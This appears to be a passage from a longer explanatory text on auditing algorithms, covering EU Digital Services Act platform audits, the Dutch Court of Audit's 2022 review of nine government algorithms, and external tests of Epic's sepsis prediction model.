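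She could not solve this by looking inside the model, because in a neural network the effect of a word depends on the words around it. With the formula used earlier for the loan model, the two scores correspond to sums of about 1.27 and 1.52, so replacing "lads" with "boys" added 0.25. If the model gave each word a fixed weight, she could look up the two weights and know that the same replacement adds 0.25 in every post. In a neural network, the replacement might lower the score of another post, and she would have to run the model to find out.

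If she traced post B as well, she would find one mistake, but she would need many cases to tell whether it was a rare accident or part of a pattern. She could run a thousand pairs of posts that differ only in this word and count how often the decision changes, or take posts that people have already judged and compare the model's error rates across languages.

Platforms make too many decisions for a few traces to represent them. TikTok removed about 112 million items between July and December 2025, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. Automated systems acted on 93.8 percent of violating content without human review, and TikTok reports that 97.6 percent of those automated decisions later proved accurate. If these percentages apply to all the removals, roughly 2.5 million automated removals in those six months were inaccurate. An auditor who traced 20 automated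 removals would still have about a 62 percent chance (0.976^20) of finding no errors. The accuracy figure also leaves out harmful posts that the systems missed.

Retraining adds another difficulty, because even post A might get a different score afterwards. Solarova and colleagues see KPMG's statement about TikTok as evidence of a structural limit of traditional audits, which check a system at one moment. Part of the problem seems avoidable. If a platform keeps old versions of its system and a record of each change, an auditor can run the same set of cases through every version used during the year.

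A single platform can contain both kinds of system. KPMG also tested whether TikTok blocks adverts containing prohibited keywords, as part of checking the ban on targeting people by sensitive data such as health or religion. A keyword list is a written rule, so tracing a few adverts gives good evidence that the block works. It gives no evidence about whether TikTok's learned systems show an innocently worded advert mainly to people with a certain illness, because no keyword is involved.

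### What an auditor finds by following a case

Walkthroughs are much better at revealing faults in the process around a model, including some that a test of the model alone would miss.

Suppose the abuse model also uses the number of times other people have reported the author. While tracing post B, the auditor notices that this number is zero, although the complaints department has several reports on file. The feed between the two systems stopped working in March, and the software has filled in zeros ever since. The model calculated its score correctly from the data it received. The log may also show that version 14 of the model scored the post, while the auditor's accuracy report describes version 15 and so doesn't cover the model that made this decision.

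She might then follow a famous football club's post that scored 0.95 and stayed up. An employee explains that the company keeps a list of important accounts whose posts staff must review before anyone removes them. This manual override may be sensible, but it means the platform treats users differently for a reason unrelated to the model. She would not find the list by sending test posts straight to the model, however many she sent.

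People can also fail to override a model when they should. Suppose a reviewer has to confirm every removal, which on paper is a safeguard against mistakes like post B. The auditor sits beside the reviewer and sees that the screen displays the score in red above the text, and that the reviewer presses "confirm" after four seconds. The auditor also finds in the log that reviewers agreed with the model in 990 of the last 1,000 cases.

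That level of agreement is suspicious but not conclusive, because the model may be right 99 percent of the time. She can check by giving other reviewers the same 1,000 posts with the scores hidden. If they would remove only 850, the original reviewers were probably following the score rather than judging the posts. The evidence comes from this comparison, though the walkthrough gave her the idea for it. The same doubt applies to any published accuracy figure that relies on reviewers who could see the system's decision.

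Faults in the surrounding process are common. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers the second round of audits, for 23 services. Some platforms had failed to send all their moderation decisions to the Commission's public database, or had sent duplicates, because their monitoring covered only part of the transmission. Manual sorting slowed reports of suspected crimes to the police. Technical errors occasionally let adverts reach users under 18. The worst results concerned the duty to tell people promptly what the platform had decided about content they reported, and how to challenge the decision. For this duty, 43 percent of the conclusions were negative. KPMG does not link each finding to a particular audit procedure, but an auditor could find all these faults by following cases and checking the records they leave.

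Audit results for recommender systems also improved in the second round. Between 13 and 25 percent of the conclusions had been negative in the first round, depending on the rule, and none were in the second. In their remaining comments, auditors mostly asked platforms to explain more clearly how they weight the factors behind a recommendation. Clearer explanations help users, but they don't show that changing a setting has the promised effect. No platform's controls were mature enough for auditors to rely on them alone.

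### Criticism of the audits and the replies

Critics often complain that companies help to define what counts as passing, because auditors base their criteria on the benchmarks that the company uses to monitor its own compliance. Claire Pershan of the Mozilla Foundation, whom Zornetta quotes, called this an "answer key against which auditors will grade their homework". The preamble to the European Commission's regulation partly supports her. Under it, the conclusion should be positive with comments if a platform meets its own benchmark but the auditor has reservations about that benchmark.

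Auditors can still reject a company's reasoning. In the 2026 round, which is not yet fully published, Pornhub again declined to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that it would push people towards less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that FTI rejected this argument and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. This case was relatively easy to judge because an auditor can see that an age check is missing without testing a model. Scott and Jahangir also caution that the risk assessments and audits do not address whether companies are keeping users safe.

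According to Zornetta, large audit firms told the Commission before the rules took effect that letting each auditor define the criteria would make the reports hard to compare and could weaken auditors' independence. One respondent to the consultation asked for "limited assurance", under which an auditor states only that it has found no sign of a material error. The Commission kept the higher level of assurance. It wrote in its explanation of the regulation that the rules should leave "sufficient flexibility for the development of good practices" while ensuring rigour from the start. Solarova and colleagues, who want more technical audits, accept that very rigid standards could fit some platforms badly and become outdated.

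The firms were right to worry about comparability. In the second round, X's auditor reached no negative conclusion on any single obligation but gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of Commission investigations. KPMG notes that the auditor of Facebook and Instagram responded to the same problem by giving no overall opinion. KPMG audits some of these platforms itself, which makes its account of such inconsistencies somewhat more credible.

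Companies can also present the same results in a flattering way. After the first round, Meta announced that it fully complied with more than 90 percent of the 54 evaluated rules, a figure that appears in MSPoweruser's *Meta's DSA compliance reached "90%" across 54 evaluated sub-articles*. This figure leaves out the obligations on which EY gave no verdict because the Commission was investigating. Including them lowers the shares to 71 percent for Facebook and 74 percent for Instagram in Zornetta's count. Meta formally responds to each finding in the audit implementation reports on its *Regulatory and Other Transparency Reports* page.

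Regulators have sometimes looked at the same features as auditors and reached a different view. FTI reviewed X's internal processes and concluded that the company gave researchers the access to public data that the law requires, but the Commission's preliminary charges accused X of failing to do so. In May 2026, the Irish media regulator opened two investigations into Meta over designs that may stop people from choosing a feed without profiling (Coimisiún na Meán, *Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram*, 2026). In 2024, EY had described Meta's recommender options as easily accessible. Opening an investigation does not establish a breach, and the design may have changed since 2024. But the regulator is examining whether people manage to use the option, and an auditor cannot learn that by finding the button herself.

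The Knight Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) notes that YouTube's risk assessment and audit both mention tools for limiting screen time, but that the risk assessment does not explain whether these tools reduce the risk of addiction. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breaks EU law. TikTok called the finding "categorically false and entirely meritless", according to Computer Weekly's *European Commission TikToks addictive design breaches EU law*.

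Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors run simulated users. For example, an auditor checking the advertising rule for minors could create some accounts that behave like teenagers and others that behave like adults, record the adverts each receives, and look for signs of profiling. This would produce evidence about the system's behaviour without relying on the company's description of it. But simulated users only approximate real ones, and Diakopoulos argues that data donated by real people give a more realistic picture of a feed.

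The next audits will include ChatGPT, for which a single trace is even weaker evidence. Because a chatbot's answers vary randomly, an auditor will have to send it each question many times to learn how it usually responds. The Commission added ChatGPT to the list as a search engine in August 2026, and Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act* gives the end of December 2026 as the deadline for meeting the additional obligations. ChatGPT's first audit should therefore be complete by about the end of 2027.

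## Documentation review: the Dutch audit office's examination of nine government algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) is the independent body that audits the Dutch central government. In 2022 it examined nine algorithms that public bodies used for tasks such as awarding rent allowance and predicting crime. Its auditors relied mainly on documents and interviews, and concluded that three algorithms met all the basic requirements and six did not. They found weaknesses in how organisations managed their algorithms, but did not establish how often any of the nine gave a wrong result.

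### Turning risks into questions

When the Court began its work on algorithms in early 2020, it found plenty of guidelines but no practical tool that covered all the main risks, so it wrote one. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* (2021) lists 63 risks and pairs each with a question for the auditor. The questions fall under four headings:

| Perspective | Questions | Main basis | Example |
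|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and accountability | 8 | COBIT, a standard for managing IT | Does the organisation monitor the algorithm regularly? |
| Model and data | 24 | Scientific literature and machine-learning practice | Do the data represent the cases the algorithm will handle? |
| Privacy | 15 | The EU's data protection law (GDPR) | Has the organisation assessed the privacy risks? |
| IT general controls | 16 | Information security standards | Do access rights change when an employee leaves? |

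Ethics is the fifth perspective. The Court gave it no separate questions but linked many of the 63 questions to principles such as fairness and human oversight.

Some questions are narrower than the risk they address. For example, one risk is that the performance measures do not fit the algorithm's purpose, but the matching question is whether the organisation has documented the model's quality. The developer of the American hospital risk score could have answered yes and supplied accurate figures on how well it predicted costs. Other questions address the risk directly, such as whether the data contain bias. For these, the strength of a "yes" as evidence depends on whether the auditor accepts a statement from staff or asks for measurements.

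The Court tried out the questions on three algorithms: a decision tree that recommended extra checks on applications, a system that detected non-standard objects for inspectors, and facial recognition for access to a site or building. In two cases, officials could not show, at least at short notice, that the IT general controls worked. One reason was that they had outsourced the algorithm and assumed the supplier had proper controls. In another case, the organisation had not stored the data because it had to comply with privacy law, so the auditors could not check the data after the algorithm had run.

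### How the Court judged the nine algorithms

For its second audit, *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022) ("Algorithms tested"), the Algemene Rekenkamer looked for algorithms that had a large impact on people or businesses and a high risk of irresponsible use. It also wanted a mix of policy areas and technologies. Because it deliberately chose risky cases, it warned against generalizing to the whole government.

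Each algorithm also had to be in use. This excluded a model that the tax authority's Benefits department had used until July 2020 to select applications for manual checks. The data protection authority had found that the model's use of nationality was discriminatory.

The auditors asked each organisation to explain how it had limited every risk in the framework and to support the explanation with documents. They also held interviews and noted what they observed during them. At least two auditors then rated each control as effective, partly effective or ineffective. They sent the ratings to the organisation for comment and revised them using any further documents. An ineffective control left a high risk unless the context or another measure reduced it. An algorithm failed if a high risk remained on any important element.

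The auditors looked at the models and could explain in outline how they worked. But the Court's account of its methods mentions no tests in which the auditors ran an algorithm, recalculated its results or compared those results with what later happened.

| Organisation | Task of the algorithm | Type | Result and main grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver testing office (CBR) | Assess medical fitness to drive | Decision tree | Passed |
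| Judicial collection agency (CJIB) | Match traffic offences to names and addresses | Data exchange | Passed |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Alert municipalities to welfare payments that may need checking | Data exchange | Passed |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Sort applications for COVID-19 business support by risk | Risk classification | Failed: IT general controls |
| Benefits department | Assess applications for rent allowance | Decision tree | Failed: IT general controls |
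| Social Insurance Bank | Assess applications for state pensions | Decision tree | Failed: IT general controls |
| Directorate-General for Migration | Find out whether a foreign national is already registered | Search function | Failed: outsourcing, IT general controls |
| National Office for Identity Data | Check passport photographs | Image recognition | Failed: outsourcing, no privacy assessment, no insight into bias, IT general controls |
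| Police | Predict where and when crime is likely | Learning algorithm | Failed: no bias check, no privacy assessment, unnecessary data, IT general controls |

None of the six organisations that failed knew whether only the right employees had access to the algorithm and its data. All three algorithms that passed were technically simple, while the only two the Court classed as complex, the photo check and the police system, failed.

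### Traffic fines: an algorithm that passed

The collection agency's algorithm looks up the number plate of a car involved in an offence in the vehicle authority's data and adds the name and address to the fine. The Algemene Rekenkamer found that the agency had a written agreement with the vehicle authority on the quality of this service, and regularly monitored its availability, performance and disruptions. The agency also had good control over access, changes and back-ups.

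This evidence suits the task because it covers the most likely causes of a misdirected fine, which are a faulty register, a broken connection or an unauthorised change to the program. The agency had an agreement that helps with the first and controls for the other two.

An auditor could estimate the error rate by ordinary sampling, because each fine is either addressed to the registered owner or not. The Court reports no such test, so its verdict supports the conclusion that the agency had suitable controls but does not show how many fines went to the wrong person.

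### Passport photographs: an algorithm that failed

The Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2022), which contains the government's answers to questions from the lower house of parliament, explains how the photo check works. An official first inspects the applicant's photo. The software then checks whether the head is centred and the right size, and whether the eyes are level. It advises the official, who makes the decision and can ignore the advice.

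The National Office for Identity Data had outsourced the development and management of the software under a contract with no clear agreements about the algorithm. As a result, the Office could not check whether the software still worked as intended and did not know which variables it used. The Court warned that the software might reject photos of people of some nationalities more often than others. The Court had no evidence that this was happening, but nobody could rule it out.

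In the interior ministry's response to the audit, *Reactie op rapport 'algoritmes getoetst'* (Ministerie van BZK, 2022), the Office said it had since assessed the privacy risks, set requirements for the supplier and established that the supplier would not change the algorithm without its knowledge. It added that it had received no complaints. These steps would answer several of the Court's objections at a second review, but none measures how often the software rejects a good photo. The lack of complaints is weak evidence, since an applicant who has to bring a new photo may not know that software was involved.

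The Office could have tested the software directly without much difficulty. According to the government's answers, the software relies partly on contrast between pixels, so skin tone is an obvious characteristic to examine. The Office could have collected photos that trained staff had approved without seeing the software's advice, then counted how many the software rejected among people with lighter and darker skin. Using the earlier formula for comparing two groups, it would need about 745 photos per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between rejection rates of 3 and 6 percent. The supplier would not have to reveal how the software worked, because the test requires only photos and the software's responses. The Office would have to repeat the test for each new version of the software.

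### Good files and unknown results

An algorithm could be well documented even if the government did not know how well it worked. The Benefits Intelligence Agency's algorithm, which passed the review, compares government records and alerts municipalities when a welfare payment may need checking. Members of parliament later asked how often municipalities acted on these alerts and how often the alerts were correct. The government answered in October 2022 that it had no figures. It did report that periodic samples of the driver testing office's automated decisions had shown no faults.

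An organisation could apparently get the top rating for its model controls without knowing whether the model's results were correct. The Netherlands Enterprise Agency said in its reply to the audit that the Algemene Rekenkamer had rated the agency's controls for governance and for model and data as fully effective. But the Algemene Rekenkamer also reported that the agency had not analysed the differences between what businesses applied for and what it awarded, so it was unclear whether the agency was right to approve or reject these applications.

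The Court found that most of the organisations did not check for bias, and concluded only that it could not rule bias out. Six of the nine algorithms did not use variables such as nationality. This is only partly reassuring, because the hospital risk score was biased even though it did not use race. The Court recommended that organisations compare results between groups, which would produce the evidence that its own audit lacked.

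Documentation review can also make an organisation look worse than it is. The police system, CAS, divided the country into areas and predicted where offences such as burglary were likely. The justice minister pointed out that the Court had rated 23 of the police's measures as fully effective, and that the police had taken most of the others but not recorded them well enough. An auditor who relies on documents has to treat an unrecorded check much like a missing one, although the two may have different consequences for the public.

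The police rejected the framework altogether. They argued that CAS made predictions about areas, not individuals, that the Netherlands Court of Audit had applied the wrong privacy law, and that staff always reviewed the output. The Court called the responses from the police and the migration directorate particularly worrying.

Part of the dispute was about facts that nobody had measured. The Court warned that if the police had watched some neighbourhoods more closely in the past, CAS would probably reproduce that bias in its predictions. The government replied that the crime data came mainly from reports by the public. This is a good answer for burglary, which victims have reason to report, but a weaker one for drug dealing, which CAS also covered. To settle this, an auditor would have to compare the predictions with a source that depends less on where the police patrol, such as a survey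 of crime victims.

### When reading the rules is enough

The Netherlands Court of Audit's 2021 audit is evidence that traditional methods can work for algorithms. The Court reported that the algorithms it had audited "could be analysed" and were not black boxes. Ministries had submitted their most important predictive and prescriptive algorithms, and the Court classed no more than 10 percent of them as sophisticated. A typical algorithm used if-then rules to decide whether owners of listed buildings were entitled to a grant.

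The rules for rent allowance are a direct translation of legislation, so an auditor can compare them with the law line by line and learn most of what matters about their design. The Benefits department's weak IT general controls are still a serious finding, because the system that contains the rules pays out €15.8 billion a year in various benefits to 5.7 million households.

The Social Insurance Bank complained that the framework was designed mainly for self-learning algorithms, while its own algorithm was simple and followed fixed rules. The complaint was reasonable, because questions about training data have little relevance to a pension formula. But the Bank failed on access and monitoring, which matter for any software.

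The 2021 finding is limited because the Netherlands Court of Audit did not check whether the ministries' lists were complete, and because being able to explain an algorithm does not show that it is accurate. The Court expected quality control to become more important as algorithms became self-learning.

Even a simple algorithm may need testing if its data are untidy. The junior justice minister asked how the migration directorate's search function could possibly be biased. The function looks for people even when their details do not match exactly, and it may more often miss names that have several spellings in the Latin alphabet. Reading the code might not show whether it does. An auditor could search for several hundred people known to be in the register, using the spellings that officials type, and count how many the function finds from each language group.

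### Systems that nobody had assessed

This kind of review is only possible if there are files to review. For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations about their AI systems and found that they were using or had used 433. For more than half of these, the organisations said they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks. Only 5 percent of the systems, or about 22, were in the public Algorithm Register.

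According to DutchNews.nl's *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024), 120 of the systems were in regular use, while 167 were still experiments. About two-thirds mainly supported internal work, such as turning speech into text, and had no direct effect on the public. A missing risk assessment matters less for an abandoned experiment than for a system that selects people for investigation.

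More worryingly, for 35 percent of the systems in use, the organisations did not know whether the system was meeting expectations, sometimes because they had never set any goals. Without goals, an auditor has no criterion for judging whether a system performs well, and reading more documents will not provide one.

The organisations classified most of their systems as "minimal risk", and the Court saw an incentive to do so, because EU law sets stricter requirements for high-risk systems. Ewout Irrgang of the Court told the Dutch broadcaster NOS that there was "a drive not to classify AI systems as risky". If an organisation decides for itself which systems need a full file, an auditor who starts from the files will miss the systems that the organisation has misclassified. The auditor would do better to start from records that do not depend on the classification, such as software contracts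 or payments to suppliers.

Registration alone does not guarantee useful records. One entry in the Algorithm Register describes software that checks passport photos. According to the entry, the developers trained it on photos of people with different demographic characteristics and know of no specific problems. But the software displays its result on screen without storing it. Officials also do not record why they accept a photo against the software's advice, because the reasons may be medical or religious. This protects applicants' privacy, but an auditor who wanted to compare results between groups would have to run a new test.

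Concerns about Dutch government algorithms have continued since the survey. In February 2026, DutchNews.nl (2026) reported errors in the probation service's risk algorithms.

### Tests proposed by five audit offices

The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK had already proposed ways to do more than review documentation. AI Standards Hub's *Auditing machine learning algorithms* (2020) dates their joint white paper to 24 November 2020, two months before the Dutch framework. The white paper contains a catalogue of audit topics, methods for testing and a spreadsheet that guides the auditor through them.

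The UK's National Audit Office, one of the five, warns that developers of machine-learning models often focus on improving a numerical performance measure and neglect fairness, transparency and compliance with the law.

Beckstrom, in *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, summarises the white paper for other public auditors. Beckstrom, the chief data scientist at Norway's audit office, begins with governance questions similar to the Dutch ones, such as whether the agency has a clear goal and can maintain the model after the consultants leave. Other checks concern the model itself:

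- *Data.* The auditor finds out whether the developers tested the model on the same data they used to train it. Suppose they report that a fraud model classifies 95 percent of cases correctly. If those cases were also the training data, the model may have partly memorised them, and it might manage only 80 percent on new ones. The reported figure would be a correct calculation but a poor guide to how the model will perform in use.
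- *Reproduction.* With the code, data and records of the hardware and software, an auditor who knows machine learning can build the model again and see whether it performs as reported.
- *Comparison with other models.* The auditor trains alternatives on the same data. If a short decision tree does almost as well as a neural network, the agency will need a good reason for using the model that is harder to explain.
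- *Fairness.* The auditor examines whether the model treats different groups similarly, and whether it has learned existing inequalities from its data.

The Dutch framework includes some of the same questions, such as whether the organisation kept training and test data separate. The main advance is that the auditor can find the answer by working with the data and the model instead of relying on the auditee. Good documentation is still necessary because nobody can rebuild a model from an incomplete record.

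Reproduction can still confirm a model that predicts the wrong thing, as it would have with the hospital risk score.

The tests also require skills that many auditors lack. The National Audit Office lists an understanding of common programming languages, model development and cloud computing. Testing the Dutch photo check would have faced a further obstacle because the agency did not have the supplier's code or data to hand over.

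The white paper drew on practical experience, including pilot audits of machine learning, according to a summary by the German audit office (Bundesrechnungshof), *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*. That summary and the British and Norwegian ones mention no audit that has since applied the catalogue. The Dutch Court helped write the white paper but used its own framework to examine the nine algorithms in 2022. Only one of the nine was a learning algorithm, so most of the tests for trained models would have been of little use.

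## Developer performance claims: a sepsis alarm tested in a hospital

The Dutch office that checked passport photos depended on its supplier for most of what it knew about the software. Hospitals that buy prediction software may likewise have only the supplier's figures to show how accurate it is. In 2021, researchers at one American hospital tested a widely used alarm, the Epic Sepsis Model, and found that it performed much worse there than its supplier had reported.

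In sepsis, an extreme reaction to an infection damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs, such as fever and a fast heart rate, also occur in many other conditions. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, built a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. The software alerts staff when a score reaches a threshold that the hospital chooses. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the first version, released in 2018. It was a logistic regression with fixed weights, like the loan model described earlier.

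### The claim and the test

Epic developed the model with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The company's information sheet put the model's accuracy at 76 percent or more, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. This figure is an AUC, the chance that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

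A team at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, then carried out an external validation, which tests a model on data from a place or period that its developers did not use. The team, which included Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh, examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. It counted a stay as sepsis if the record either met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or showed a sepsis diagnosis code, two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction, all within six hours.

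The AUC was 0.63. With the threshold set at a score of 6, the results were as follows (the published counts give the other cells by subtraction):

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model's sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases that triggered an alert, was 33 percent. Its specificity, the share of other stays that triggered none, was about 83 percent. Staff would have received alerts for 18 percent of stays, and about 12 percent of those alerts would have been correct. They would therefore have had to evaluate about eight patients to find one with sepsis, as the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* also reports. Healthcare Innovation reports 15 for alerts issued once per patient, but the counts in the table fit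 eight. If staff reassessed patients whenever the score exceeded 6, looking for sepsis within the next four hours, they would need 109 evaluations to find one case.

Many of the correct alerts were for patients whom doctors were already treating. Of the 843 patients with sepsis who triggered an alert, all but 183 received timely antibiotics, meaning before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards. Of the 1,709 patients with sepsis whom the model missed, 60 percent still received timely antibiotics, and about 680 got neither an alert nor prompt treatment. The alarm therefore caught about one in five of the patients with sepsis who did not get timely antibiotics.

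### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up, without the tuning a hospital does before switching the alarm on. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that the low threshold they tested suits a rapid-response team willing to check many patients, and that ward doctors and nurses would use a higher one and see fewer false alarms. Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients staff might otherwise have missed.

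The point about thresholds is only partly convincing. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the model would have missed more cases than the two-thirds it already missed. The AUC covers every possible threshold, so changing the threshold could not have raised it above 0.63. Jercich also notes that 6 was within the range Epic recommended. Staff would have had to deal with about 38 alerts for each of the 183 patients.

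Epic's argument about the definition of sepsis was stronger. Singh accepted that the company's analysis was not wrong, but said that the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated them from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Both AUCs could therefore be correct. But a hospital buys an alarm to find sepsis that its doctors have not yet noticed, and Epic's definition largely excludes those cases.

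The first version also used antibiotics as an input. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the possible reasons for that version's poor performance. A doctor who suspects sepsis prescribes antibiotics, which can raise the score and lead the software to warn the doctor about sepsis they already suspected. To test for this problem, researchers used only data recorded before patients with sepsis had received tests or treatment. The model then did no better than a coin toss, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

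Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, which linked the system to a 4 percent reduction in deaths from sepsis. Evidence about deaths is in principle more useful than an AUC, because the alarm is meant to prevent them. But the reduction could also reflect other changes the hospital made at the same time.

The Michigan team changed both the hospital and the definition of sepsis, so its result does not separate their effects on the gap between 0.76 and 0.63. In later studies, the AUC varied with both factors, but only the spread between hospitals was wider than that 0.13 gap. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, applied three standard definitions to the same scores from Epic's newer model and obtained AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. Wong and colleagues used one definition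 to test the old model at four health systems, where its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

### How distribution shift arises in a hospital

In a hospital, the data a model meets can differ from its training data in several ways.

A model may be less accurate at a new hospital because the patients there are different. Suppose that at the hospitals where a model was trained, 20 in every 100 patients with a fast heart rate and a low white blood cell count had sepsis. Another hospital has a large cancer ward, where chemotherapy often produces the same readings, and only 5 in 100 such patients have sepsis. The model gives both groups the same score because their readings are the same. If that score is right for the training hospitals, it is four times as high as it should be at the new one.

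This seems to have affected Epic's first version. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model performed worse at hospitals that had more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers a very different setting, two county emergency departments in Texas. The model detected 14.7 percent of sepsis cases there, only 7.6 percent of its alerts were correct, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

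Hospitals may record different information even about similar patients. If nurses at the original hospitals ordered a certain blood test only when a patient worried them, the model would learn that having a result at all is a sign of danger. At a hospital that tests everyone on arrival, having a result would no longer indicate danger, but the model would still add the same amount to every patient's score. Epic's newer model has a related weakness. In the first hour, it is unreliable for patients without a complete blood count, and hospitals differ in how quickly they can produce one.

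The third way is through the alarm itself, because staff respond to it. Suppose it flags 100 patients, 20 of whom would develop sepsis if nobody intervened. Nurses act early and prevent 8 of these cases, so the records show sepsis in only 12 of the 100. Because the alarm worked, the share of correct alerts appears to be 12 percent instead of 20. If the developers then retrain the model on these records, it will learn to rate patients like those 8 as low risk.

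Alerts can also inflate an alarm's measured accuracy by changing what doctors order. Researchers often identify sepsis from records by looking for a blood culture and antibiotics together with signs of organ failure. A doctor who sees an alert may order the culture and antibiotics as a precaution, causing a doubtful case to be recorded as sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results. A large effect is unlikely, because they found no significant change in the rate of recorded sepsis after the new model was introduced, and all four health systems had already been using the old alarm. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores from clinicians throughout their study.

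### When sepsis becomes rarer

Alerts can become less useful even if a model distinguishes between sick and healthy patients as well as before. The share of correct alerts, known as the positive predictive value, depends on three quantities:

share correct = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition. Take the rounded Michigan figures of 33 percent for sensitivity and 83 percent for specificity, and apply them to 10,000 stays at two hospitals with different rates of sepsis:

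| | 7 percent have sepsis | 2 percent have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Cases of sepsis | 700 | 200 |
| Correct alerts (33 percent of cases) | 231 | 66 |
| False alerts (17 percent of other stays) | 1,581 | 1,666 |
| All alerts | 1,812 | 1,732 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 12.7 percent | 3.8 percent |

Staff at the second hospital would have to check about 26 patients to find one case, compared with about 8 at the first. The total number of alerts barely changes, so a manager who monitored only that total would not notice the difference. The AUC would also stay the same if sensitivity and specificity held at every threshold, so the supplier's figure could remain accurate while the alarm lost most of its usefulness.

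The range in the example is realistic, because sepsis rates at the four health systems in the 2026 study ran from 2.2 to 7.1 percent. In practice, sensitivity and specificity also vary from place to place, so an auditor cannot correct a supplier's figures by adjusting for prevalence alone.

### The redesigned model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own past patients before using it. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient encounters from the period immediately after each health system introduced it. To compare the sites fairly, they set each site's threshold so that the model detected 60 percent of sepsis cases.

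| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Threshold | Correct alerts | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

The new version outperformed the old one at every site. Epic's own tests at three sites had found AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the independent results broadly agreed with the developer's. The results also support Epic's earlier argument that each hospital has to choose its own threshold. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have missed more than 40 percent of Michigan's cases.

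The last column shows patients who met the criteria for sepsis within their first hour, before a blood count was available. The researchers excluded them because Epic advises against using scores at that stage. If these patients received no alert, the model detected about 42 percent of all sepsis cases at Michigan (60 percent of the remaining 69.9 percent). The model could hardly have warned of these cases much earlier, but a hospital that reads "60 percent" should know that the figure excludes them.

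The AUC also depends on which patients the researchers include. Dutta and colleagues examined 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham in 2024, and 68 percent of these were emergency visits that ended without admission. Few such patients have sepsis, and a model can easily give most of them low scores. Under the definition that Epic used for training, the AUC was 0.89 for all encounters but 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department. It was also 0.75 for scores from before the first order for lactic acid, a test that doctors request when they suspect sepsis. At Wong and colleagues' sites, the AUC fell much less, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when they measured it before clinicians had shown any sign of suspecting sepsis.

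Most alerts are still false. At one of the thresholds tested at Mass General Brigham, the model found 82 percent of sepsis cases, and 11.4 percent of its alerts were correct. Another 2026 evaluation, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, reports a sensitivity of 62 percent and about six false alerts for each correct one. Wong and colleagues did not study whether the new version reduces deaths.

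Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 health-care organisations still used the original model, while 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new one for live predictions.

### What a supplier's document can prove

Epic's information sheet may well have been accurate about the three health systems where the company developed the model. But it was poor evidence about Michigan, which had different patients and wanted the alarm to do something the figure did not measure. The sheet's data were also at least three years old when the Michigan test began, and about ten years old by Epic's 2025 count.

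An auditor who reviewed the documents could easily have accepted the figure. The sheet would have satisfied the Dutch framework's question about documented quality. Auditing standards generally treat a knowledgeable outsider as a more reliable source than the auditee. A supplier is outside the hospital and knows the model better than anyone, but it also has a financial interest in selling it.

Before relying on a supplier's figure, the auditor should find out which patients it covers, when they were treated, how the supplier defined the outcome, and whether the predictions came before or after doctors acted. The auditor should also check which version of the model the figure describes. Retraining Epic's second model on a hospital's own patients changes its weights, so Epic's figures can only suggest how the retrained model will perform. Wong and colleagues could not say how the model performs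 without local retraining, because all four health systems in their study had retrained it.

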